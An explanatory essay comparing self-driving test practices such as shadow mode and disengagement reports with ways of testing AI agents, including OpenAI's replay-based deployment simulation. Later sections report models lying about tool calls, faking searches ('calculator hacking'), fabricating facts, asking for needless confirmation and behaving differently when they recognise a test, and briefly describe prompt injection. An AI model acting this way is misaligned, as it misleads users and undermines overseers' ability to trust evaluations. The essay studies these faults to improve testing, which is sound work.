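# Shadow mode, disengagement reports and field trials for AI agents

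## Testing on public roads and testing AI agents at work

Shadow mode, disengagement reports and geofenced pilots are three ways of testing self-driving cars on public roads. In shadow mode, the driving software runs without controlling the car. A disengagement report gives the number of times control passed from the software to a human during a test. A geofenced pilot limits the cars to an approved area and approved conditions. All three rely on evidence from real traffic because a car that does well in a simulator or on a test track can still fail on the road. Similarly, an AI agent, which is an AI model that acts through software tools, can do well in tests and still fail once it works on real files, accounts and payments. It is an open question how much these road-testing methods would help developers of AI agents.

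### The car and its test driver

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, at least under stated conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for road tests, defines this task in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, signalling and watching for other road users, but not choosing the destination. A feature that keeps a car in its lane while a human drives is not an automated driving system.

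Most autonomous driving systems are a chain of modules. One module detects surrounding objects from camera, radar and laser data, the next predicts where those objects will move, a third plans a path, and a fourth turns the path into steering and braking. Lou, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, interviewed developers at ten companies and surveyed 100 more. Several interviewees said that their detection and prediction modules rely heavily on neural networks, which have no written logic for an engineer to check line by line. Engineers therefore have to test such a module in a given situation to learn what it does there.

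When a self-driving vehicle is first tested on public roads, a trained test driver monitors it and must be ready to take over. California's rules require the test driver to sit in the driver's seat, know the system's limitations, have a clean driving record and complete training that includes practice in recovering from hazardous situations. At Waymo, the self-driving company that began as a Google project, test drivers watch the vehicle but don't steer or navigate while the system is on, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020).

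A human takeover can prevent a crash, but it also hides what the car would have done next, so Waymo simulates the seconds after each takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects over more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona. Of these, 29 happened only in the simulation and are estimates of what would have happened if a human had not taken over.

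### Why simulators and test tracks were not enough

Simulation is cheap, repeatable and harmless, and developers use it heavily, but every simulator relies on approximate models of roads, traffic, sensors and vehicle physics. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the resulting mismatch and describes two ways it can make a test misleading. If simulated conditions are easier than real ones, the test gives false confidence because it misses failures that would occur on the road. Faults in the simulator can cause false alarms, which lead engineers to spend time on defects the car does not have. Different simulators can also give different results for the same system. Only 61 of the 235 studies measured the mismatch in more than one respect, such as both sensor data and vehicle dynamics, and even those measurements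 do not show which discrepancies change a test's result.

A closed track removes part of the problem because the car and the physics are real, but the traffic is still staged. Two of the developers Lou and colleagues interviewed said that setting up scenarios often took two weeks to a month, which limits how many a company can try. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) adds that strictly controlled, repeatable track tests vary so little that developers can optimise a system for them. Rare events also form a long tail, in which each event is improbable but there are too many to list. One developer told Lou and colleagues that on California highways the system had trouble distinguishing lane lines at sunset, which nobody had expected when planning the track scenarios.

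That case is the best argument for road testing, because testers can't stage a scenario they haven't thought of. Waymo (2020) lists discovering unknown risks and checking its simulator against reality among the purposes of its road miles. In California, a company may not test on public roads until it has tested under controlled conditions that resemble the intended ones as closely as practicable. However, road testing is slow, and Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that it exposes other road users to the failures it is looking for.

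### Three practices from the road

In shadow mode, the software under test receives live sensor data and records what it would have done, while a human or an already approved system drives. Its mistakes hurt nobody, but its choices also have no effect on the traffic. This makes the test open-loop; in a closed-loop test, the system's choices change what happens next. Schwall and colleagues describe how an open-loop test can mislead. If the software would have slowed for a pedestrian near a crosswalk but the human driver kept going, the car behind also keeps its speed in the recording. A naive replay then shows a rear-end collision that an ordinary driver would have avoided by braking.

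A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during a test, started by the system or by the test driver. Companies testing in California had to report their disengagements, and distance per disengagement became a common measure of reliability. Lou and colleagues cite about 48,000 kilometres per disengagement for Waymo in 2020. The figure depends on which switches are counted. Schwall and colleagues call every switch a disengagement, while California required companies to report only certain safety-relevant ones. The state dropped the reports in 2026, and California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* mentions the over-reporting of routine switches.

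A geofenced pilot lets the system drive within operating limits, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which it is approved. The geofence is the part of those limits that can be drawn on a map. Waymo's driverless cars covered 65,000 miles between January 2019 and September 2020 in one part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, by day and night but not in heavy rain or dust storms. The company enters a new place in steps, first with humans driving, then with the system driving while a test driver supervises, then with nobody at the wheel. A pilot's results are evidence mainly about the conditions it covered, so a good record in dry Arizona suburbs is little evidence of how well the system would drive in snow.

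### An AI agent at work

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Each use of a tool is called a tool call. The model reads its task, makes a call, and uses the result to choose the next call, continuing until it finishes or stops to ask something. The sequence of steps and results on one task is called the agent's trajectory.

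Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, found that software work was the most common use, making up nearly half of tool calls. For example, an online shop might have a bug that charges some customers twice for delivery, and a developer might ask an agent to find the fault, put a fix on the live site and correct the orders already affected.

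| Step | What the agent does | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report and the checkout code | Nothing has changed, so there is nothing to undo |
| 2 | Edits the faulty function | Yes, by restoring the earlier version of the file |
| 3 | Runs the shop's automated tests | Usually nothing to undo, unless a wrong setting points the tests at the live database |
| 4 | Adds the change to the code that the whole team shares | Yes, though colleagues may already have built on it |
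| 5 | Deploys the new version to the live site | The code, yes, within minutes; the orders taken in the meantime stand |
| 6 | Corrects the stored totals of past orders | Only if somebody kept a backup or a log of the old values |
| 7 | Refunds customers and emails them | The email, no; the money, only if customers cooperate |

The early steps, unlike the last ones, resemble driving on a closed track. The table also shows that whether a step is reversible depends as much on where the command runs as on the command itself. A command that harmlessly deletes a record from a test copy may destroy the only copy when run on the live database. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, giving an email to a customer as its example. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic had to judge most calls in isolation, and a deployment that looks reversible on its own may be followed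 by three hours of wrong charges.

The person who approves or refuses an agent's actions is the closest equivalent to a test driver. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a person used to approve each action by default. Since August 2026, a classifier has done most of this checking on most plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.

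### Failures that appear only in use

Self-driving cars and AI agents are hard to test mainly because some of their failures appear only in real use, where they can cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It was designed not to apply emergency braking once a crash had become unavoidable, and left that response to the test driver. The driver was looking at a phone until about a second before the collision.

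The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing causes. It also found that because the system was still in development and could be expected to fail, the danger to the public depended on the safeguards around it, a finding that applies well beyond Uber. Uber had switched off the vehicle's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. That left the driver as the main safeguard, and her attention had drifted, which the NTSB calls a typical effect of complacency about automation.

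A recent trial of an AI agent went better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and restored limited access. The small trial revealed what the earlier tests had missed, as the sunset had on the California highways, but only because the model actually failed while working on real tasks.

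### Where cars and agents differ

The resemblance is close enough to make the road practices worth studying. Six differences bear on whether they would work for agents.

- A car does one job and an agent does many. Apart from programming, Anthropic found agents retrieving patients' medical records, trading cryptocurrency and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory, though some of this activity may have been simulated. Miles give road tests a common unit of exposure, the amount of use over which one counts events. It is much less clear what the unit should be when one tool call reads a file and the next moves money.

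- A car's boundary is physical, and an agent's is mostly digital. A car in Phoenix cannot hit anyone in Tucson, whereas an agent with the right password can change a system on another continent. What holds it in is a set of permissions, and somebody has to set them correctly. In return, a developer can often copy a database and give the agent the copy, which nobody can do with a city.

- New versions arrive quickly. This troubles road testing as well: the results that Schwall and colleagues published in late 2020 mainly described the software of 2019, as they acknowledge. AI models may turn over faster still. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a study of four models from a single series, using conversations from a period of only eight months. A trial that takes a year may deliver its verdict on a model that nobody uses any more.

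- Copies of the same system can fail together. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* recounts how some 20 cars of the operator Cruise lost contact with their control centre and jammed a street in San Francisco. The cause there was a lost connection, not an error in driving, but a flaw in shared software could spread in the same way. One AI model may be working for thousands of customers at once.

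- Agents meet people who want them to fail. Nearly all the contacts in Waymo's Phoenix data involved a mistake or a broken traffic rule by some other road user, and mistakes of that kind are not aimed at the software. The programmer Simon Willison separates two dangers for agents. One is accidental damage, such as clearing a live database. The other, and the more worrying in Willison's view, is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. A low failure rate during a quiet trial may not survive the arrival of someone who is looking for the weak spot.

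- An AI model may be able to tell that it is in a test. Engineers can tune a car to a track, but the car does not behave better because it has recognised the track as a test. A language model may pick up such cues from the wording of an artificial task and act differently. OpenAI has tried to get round this by taking recent conversations with an older model, removing that model's replies and having an unreleased model write new ones. Real conversations avoid most of the cues, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. An agent needs more than a conversation, however. It needs results from its tools, and either somebody simulates those or the agent gets them from live systems.

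## Shadow mode in cars

Real inputs are easy to get in a shadow test in a car, since the cameras record the road whoever is driving. The software's decisions are harder to judge because the car never carries them out. Tesla made the method well known in 2016, and most public accounts of it concern Tesla's cars. Customers drive these cars themselves with help from Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system.

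### From the sensors to a new version

The most detailed public description is in a patent that Tesla applied for in 2019. Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, describes how cars can pick out useful recordings and send them to the company. Karpathy led Tesla's AI work at the time. Together with press reports of Karpathy's talks, the patent gives this sequence:

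1. The car's sensors send the software under test the same kind of data that the software already in use receives.
2. The software computes an output, such as a decision to brake or a prediction that the car on the right will change lanes. The car does not act on it.
3. A program compares the output with something else, which may be the driver's action, another sensor's reading, an older network's output or what happened a few seconds later.
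4. If the result meets a preset condition, called a trigger, the car saves the sensor data. Some triggers skip the comparison and look for a type of scene.
5. The car uploads the saved data over Wi-Fi or a mobile network.
6. People and large neural networks label the data. Engineers then retrain the software and install the new version in the cars.

In the patent, the trigger is a small classifier. It takes an intermediate output of the neural network that the car already runs and scores how likely the scene is to show, for example, a tunnel exit. Engineers can train it on as few as a hundred examples and send it to the cars without changing the driving software. The car uploads a recording only if the score passes a threshold and any other conditions are met. These can include a limit of one recording every 30 minutes or a recent disengagement of an automated feature.

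### Two comparisons under one name

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have self-driving hardware. Chapman (2016), in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, reported that the system would first run in shadow mode and record when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped that a statistically significant amount of this data would one day persuade regulators to let the system control the car. This version of shadow mode is meant to show whether the software or the driver is safer.

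At an event for investors in 2019, Karpathy described a more modest use. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019), Tesla had trained a network to predict when another car would move into the Tesla's lane. The company ran the network in shadow mode, then began to use it in customers' cars about three months before the event. Whether the other car moved over is clear within a few seconds, so nobody has to decide what a good driver would have done. Another patent, Tesla's *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*, applies the same principle by using a series of frames to find the correct label for one moment.

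By 2021 Tesla was also using shadow mode to train new networks. It was removing radar from its cars and needed a network that could judge distance and speed from cameras alone. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes a talk by Karpathy on how the company built it. Tesla ran the new network silently in customers' cars and compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. The team went through this cycle of silent running, correction and retraining seven times.

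Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports 221 triggers, all written by hand. Some fired when two cameras disagreed or when the camera and the radar did. Others fired on scenes that engineers expected to be hard, such as tunnel entrances or cars with objects on the roof. When someone in the audience asked whether software could generate the triggers, Karpathy doubted it, because a person has to guess that tunnels will be a problem. This limits how well shadow mode can find problems that nobody foresaw, because the engineers will see them only if one of the general disagreement triggers happens to fire.

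### What Tesla's cars have actually run

Nearly all of this comes from Tesla. The company's fullest statement to a regulator is a letter to the California DMV covering the year to the end of November 2017. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine, quoted it at length in February 2018. Tesla wrote that features in shadow mode run "without actuating vehicle controls", and that it compares them with both Autopilot and human driving. It said the fleet consisted of hundreds of thousands of customers' cars and the data covered billions of miles. Tesla also reported that it had not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year and so had no disengagements to report.

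Press coverage often repeated such statements as fact. The day after the 2016 announcement, Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* described the comparison with drivers based on what Musk had told reporters. A CleanTechnica writer had spent years asking experts how much Tesla used shadow mode. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports that Musk finally answered at that year's event, telling the audience that the network learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off.

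There is little independent evidence about Tesla's shadow mode. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* reports that in 2017 a hacker known as "verygreen" found a neural network in a Tesla's software that could recognise construction zones, which Autopilot did not yet show to drivers. It also reports that several owners had noticed their cars uploading more data. These findings support the claim that Tesla ran unreleased recognition software in the background and collected recordings, but they do not show that the cars continuously compared a complete driving system with their drivers, as the 2016 announcement had promised.

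The figure of billions of miles is far larger than the amount of driving used for training. The training set that Karpathy described in 2021 held one million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours. Even at 65 miles per hour, that is less than 200,000 miles. A large fleet gives the triggers more driving to search, but engineers train only on the small part that the triggers select.

### What a shadow test can measure

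Error rates are clearest for lane-change prediction. Suppose other cars moved in front of the test cars 1,000 times in one week. The network predicted 900 of these moves and another 300 that never happened. It missed 100 of the 1,000 moves, a miss rate of 10%, and 300 of its 1,200 predictions, or 25%, were false alarms. For decisions such as braking, engineers can calculate a disagreement rate, which is the share of decisions on which the software and the driver differ, or the number of such differences per mile.

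These rates are sound only if the cars count every prediction and every event, including the ordinary ones. Uploaded clips are a poor substitute because a car that saves at most one recording every 30 minutes, and only when a score is high, collects unusual moments. If the software fails in 40% of those clips, its failure rate on the road could still be very low.

The driver's response can also distort the results by changing the outcome that a prediction is checked against. A driver who sees another car edging over may slow down, which opens a gap and encourages the car to move in, or may speed up and close the gap. The problem is worse for collision warnings. If the software predicts a crash and the driver prevents it by braking, a simple comparison with the outcome would count a correct warning as a false alarm.

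Nobody can tell from the counts how often the system would crash if it were driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of recent methods, lists three things that a test on fixed recordings cannot measure: errors that build up, interaction with other road users, and recovery from the system's own mistakes. Musk's 2016 plan depended on all three, because the claim was that the system would avoid crashes when it was in control.

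### If the software had braked earlier

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the car ahead begins to slow. The shadow software would brake at once, slowing the car by 3 metres per second every second. The driver brakes just as hard, but 1.5 seconds later.

| Time after the software's decision | Real car: distance and speed | Car under the software: distance and speed | Gap between the two positions |
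|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10.0 m, 20 m/s | 9.6 m, 18.5 m/s | 0.4 m |
| 1.5 s | 30.0 m, 20 m/s | 26.6 m, 15.5 m/s | 3.4 m |
| 3.0 s | 56.6 m, 15.5 m/s | 46.5 m, 11 m/s | 10.1 m |

The recording is still a fair guide to what would have happened for the first half-second, but not after three seconds, because by then the cameras were filming from ten metres ahead of where the software's car would have been. If another vehicle was ten metres behind the real car at that moment, a replay would show it hitting the software's car. Schwall and colleagues describe this kind of false rear-end collision.

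The software's later decisions are no more useful, because they respond to a car that did not follow its earlier ones. One second after the software first calls for braking, its cameras show that the car has not slowed, so it may call for harder braking than it would have needed if the car had obeyed. Each decision in a shadow log is therefore a first response to a situation that the driver created. Engineers can use the log to see that the software reacted 1.5 seconds before the driver. To learn whether braking early would have prevented a crash or caused one, they have to simulate the seconds that follow, as Waymo does after a human takeover.

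### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Shadow mode is open-loop testing on live data. *DriveE2E* (2025), which presents a driving benchmark, classifies tests by what controls the other traffic and where the system's sensor data come from. In an open-loop test, the traffic and sensor data both come from a recording. In a typical closed-loop test, algorithms control the other cars and a simulator generates the sensor data. *DriveE2E* is a hybrid in which the tested car moves freely through simulated scenes, but the other cars follow recorded paths and do not react to it.

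*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari et al., 2024) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same planners, the software that chooses a car's path. It used nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded driving. Planners trained on human driving scored best in open loop, but a simple rule-based model of how one car follows another scored best in closed loop. The simulated traffic used a similar model, which may have given that planner an unfair advantage.

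In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used the same benchmark to test a rule-based planner with an added learned forecasting component. The addition raised the planner's open-loop score, even though the car's manoeuvres were identical.

More recent work suggests that how well open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving depends largely on what they score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners tested both ways. It starts with the traditional measure, the distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven planners but ranked sixth in closed loop. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, though the scores it prints give about −0.14. Neither value differs reliably from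 zero, but with only seven planners a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

The second measure, from a benchmark called NAVSIM, checks a planned path of four seconds for safety and progress:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The first two terms multiply everything else, so a crash that is the planner's fault brings the whole score to zero. Wang and colleagues compared this score with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short simulated routes with traffic that reacts.

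| Planner | Open-loop score (rank) | Closed-loop score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) |

The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is a strong result for eight planners, although closed-loop scores can vary by about five points between runs. The exception is SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores in open loop but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also report that the version of Bench2Drive they used leaves those penalties out of the main score and relaxes the time limit, so the cause remains unclear.

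Recorded traffic never reacts to the planner in shadow mode, so cutting in sharply looks safer than it is, and a planner that keeps well away from other road users is barely penalized for being unable to get through a busy junction. Small errors can also grow. A planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score, but on a full route it may miss a green light and fall further behind.

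Waymo has the best evidence in favour of open-loop testing. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a series of related models with increasing amounts of computing power. Closed-loop failures and open-loop errors both fell along a power law, and the researchers concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They note that the earlier studies had compared different models. Shadow mode is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of one network than for choosing between different designs. But Waymo varied the scale of training, whereas a network retrained on triggered clips has also learned from a different selection of scenes.

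The same doubt applies to predicting other cars' movements, the use of shadow mode that Tesla described in 2019. *Closing the Loop* (2025) tests prediction models by running them inside planners in closed loop, because open-loop accuracy is an inadequate test. Predicting more lane changes helps only if the planner responds sensibly to the predictions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test on real recordings together with one closed-loop test in which the traffic reacts. Shadow mode can supply only the test on real recordings.

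### Disagreement with the driver

Comparing software with a driver is a good way to find errors only if the driver is usually right and there is usually one right thing to do. Su Qingtao interviewed Chinese engineers about shadow mode for the industry site 42HOW, and several doubted these assumptions. Drivers make mistakes, and two good drivers may handle the same situation differently. One engineer gave the example of a driver who coasts to save fuel. If the software would not have coasted, the car uploads a recording, even though the difference has nothing to do with safety.

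The problem gets worse as the software improves. Suppose that in every 1,000 decisions the driver is wrong twice, the software and the driver choose different but equally good actions ten times, and the two are never wrong at the same moment. If the software makes 20 errors, there are 32 disagreements, and 63% of them are software errors. Once engineers have cut the software's errors to one, there are 13 disagreements, and only 8% are software errors. A falling disagreement rate is at first a sign of improvement, but the rate levels off well above zero, and reviewers spend a growing share of their time on clips in which the software did nothing wrong.

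One engineer quoted by Su proposes sorting disagreements by size, treating a large difference as a sign that the driver probably made a mistake and a small one as a sign that the software needs tuning. That may work when someone presses the accelerator instead of the brake, but it is dangerous as a general rule, because software that has failed to see a pedestrian will also differ greatly from a driver who is braking hard.

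Even when the software is at fault, the disagreement does not show which part of it failed. If the software would have braked for no reason, the detection module may have reported an obstacle that was not there, or the prediction module may have wrongly predicted that someone would cut in. According to Su, engineers often have to trace the fault by hand, which is expensive.

Agreement between the software and the driver can also be misleading. Su describes detection faults that later processing smooths over, so the planned path matches the driver's and triggers that rely on comparison with the driver don't fire. Tesla's comparisons between cameras and radar could catch some of these faults. Mistakes that the software shares with the driver, such as taking a bend too fast, are harder to find. Under the extended NAVSIM score, a planner is not penalized for breaking a rule if the human driver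 in the recording broke it too.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a Waymo dataset that includes a score based on human raters' preferences, in addition to the distance between the proposed path and the one the driver took. Raters can accept more than one good path and can give the driver's own path a low score, but they are still judging a proposed path that no car has driven.

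## Shadow mode for AI agents

Silent testing is harder with an AI agent than with a car, because the agent gets most of its information from its own tool calls. If nobody carries out a call, no result comes back, so the developer has to decide where the results will come from.

### Four set-ups

Suppose an online shop wants to try a new model for answering customers and issuing refunds. It could do so in four ways.

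| Set-up | What happens | What reaches real customers | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent parallel run | The new model gets live requests alongside the current system, and the shop only logs its output | Nothing | How customers would have responded, and what any tool call would have returned |
| Draft for approval | The new model proposes a reply or a refund, and an employee approves, edits or rejects it | Whatever the employee approves | What the model would do without supervision |
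| Replay of past conversations | The shop cuts last month's conversations off just before a reply, and the new model writes that reply | Nothing | How customers would have responded, and how the model handles this month's requests |
| Replay with simulated tools | The new model also makes tool calls, and a tool simulator returns plausible results | Nothing, if the simulator cannot change live systems | Whether the real systems would have returned the same results |

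The model can affect people only in the set-up where an employee approves its drafts, so only this set-up shows real consequences. But the record measures the combined performance of the model and the employee. If employees approve 98 of every 100 drafts, the drafts may be good, or the employees may have stopped reading them closely, as Uber's test driver stopped watching the road. Utah used this set-up in an early phase of a trial of AI prescribing, with physicians approving the system's decisions.

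A silent parallel run uses today's requests, including kinds that nobody made last month. Replay uses older requests, but the shop can give the same conversations to several models, or to one model again after a fix, and compare the results. Like shadow mode in cars, both are open-loop, because the customer's next message never depends on the new model's reply. A tool simulator closes the loop for tool calls, but its results are only as realistic as its imitation of the real systems.

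### One reply or three hundred steps

A single reply is easy to shadow because the conversation so far usually contains most of what the model needs, and a reviewer can judge the reply without knowing how the customer would have answered. A long task is harder because the result of each tool call depends on the calls before it. For example, in the recording from the shop whose checkout charged some customers twice for delivery, the old agent opened the checkout code first. If the new agent starts by querying the database for the affected orders, the recording doesn't contain the result of that query.

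Suppose the new agent departs from the recorded path with probability e at each step. If the steps are independent and an agent that has left the path never returns, the probability that it is still on the path after T steps is

(1 − e)^T

| Chance of departing at each step | Still on the path after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
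| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | about 1 in 5 million |

If a run has a 1% chance of leaving the path at each step, half of the runs have left it by step 69. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which describes OpenAI's replay method, Marcus Williams and colleagues at the company note that a typical agent trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls.

The formula is a simplification, because some agents return to the path, for example after reading the same two files in a different order. But two different models may well differ at more than one step in a hundred. The runs that stay on the path are also the least informative, because in them the new agent did exactly what the old one had done.

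A developer could instead return the agent to the recorded path after every step and ask only for its next step. That would give 300 first responses, each comparable to the first half-second of braking in a car's shadow log, but the developer could not see how a mistake at step 40 would affect step 200.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, avoids most of this problem in ordinary chat by testing one reply at a time. It has five steps:

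1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers were not already tracking.
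4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each one. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Because of the last step, the forecast can turn out to be wrong, unlike an ordinary test score. In early experiments, simulating several turns of a conversation instead of one did not noticeably improve the estimates.

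Williams and colleagues applied the method to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed personal identifiers and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They left out business accounts, programming work in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files, so the results are about chat and provide little evidence about agents. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, and nine concerned the model's conduct, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

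### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a test for this, Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the real rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

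Part of this lead comes from one category, extremist content. Every model had a perfect score there on the older test, so the test predicted no change in three of the 13 cases, and the researchers counted all three as misses. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the older test seven. Counting the three misses is fair, because a test that can no longer register a change is a poor way to predict one, but the evidence that replay is better in general is weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

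Deployment simulation compared less favorably with a simpler method, the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that each fault will be as common in the new model as in the last one. The researchers had predicted that simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but it did not. They registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They later found and corrected errors in the figures for both baselines. In the table, p is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were better.

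| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April 2026, after release, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after the corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

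Only the March forecasts existed when OpenAI released the model, and they did not reliably beat either baseline. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favoured the previous-rate baseline. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer than that baseline in eight. However, this comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories that changed a lot. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

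The individual forecasts were uneven. These are six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
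| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools accurately predicted a threefold increase, which the previous model's rate could not have revealed. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, which had predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate. Instead, the rate tripled.

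OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically have been forecast as about 7 or 15. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are hundreds of times more common than others in every model, and a forecaster who knew only this pattern would also get a high correlation.

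### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on a sample of its own real conversations. Any difference from its rates in the real product had to come from the environment. To isolate the effect of the conversation sample, they compared these results with GPT-5.4's results on GPT-5.2's conversations.

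The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. If they are right, the worst errors were an engineering problem and should shrink. But calculator hacking involves misusing a tool, and tools are the hardest part of an agent's environment to reproduce.

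As with shadow tests of driving networks, a comparison between two simulated models is more trustworthy than either absolute rate, because a constant bias matters less in a comparison. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates were far too low, but a developer comparing them would have correctly inferred that little had changed.

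The results also depend on which conversations are sampled. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

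### Faults too rare to find

Replay can find only faults that occur in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure faults that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a service handled 100 million messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur 500 times a day.

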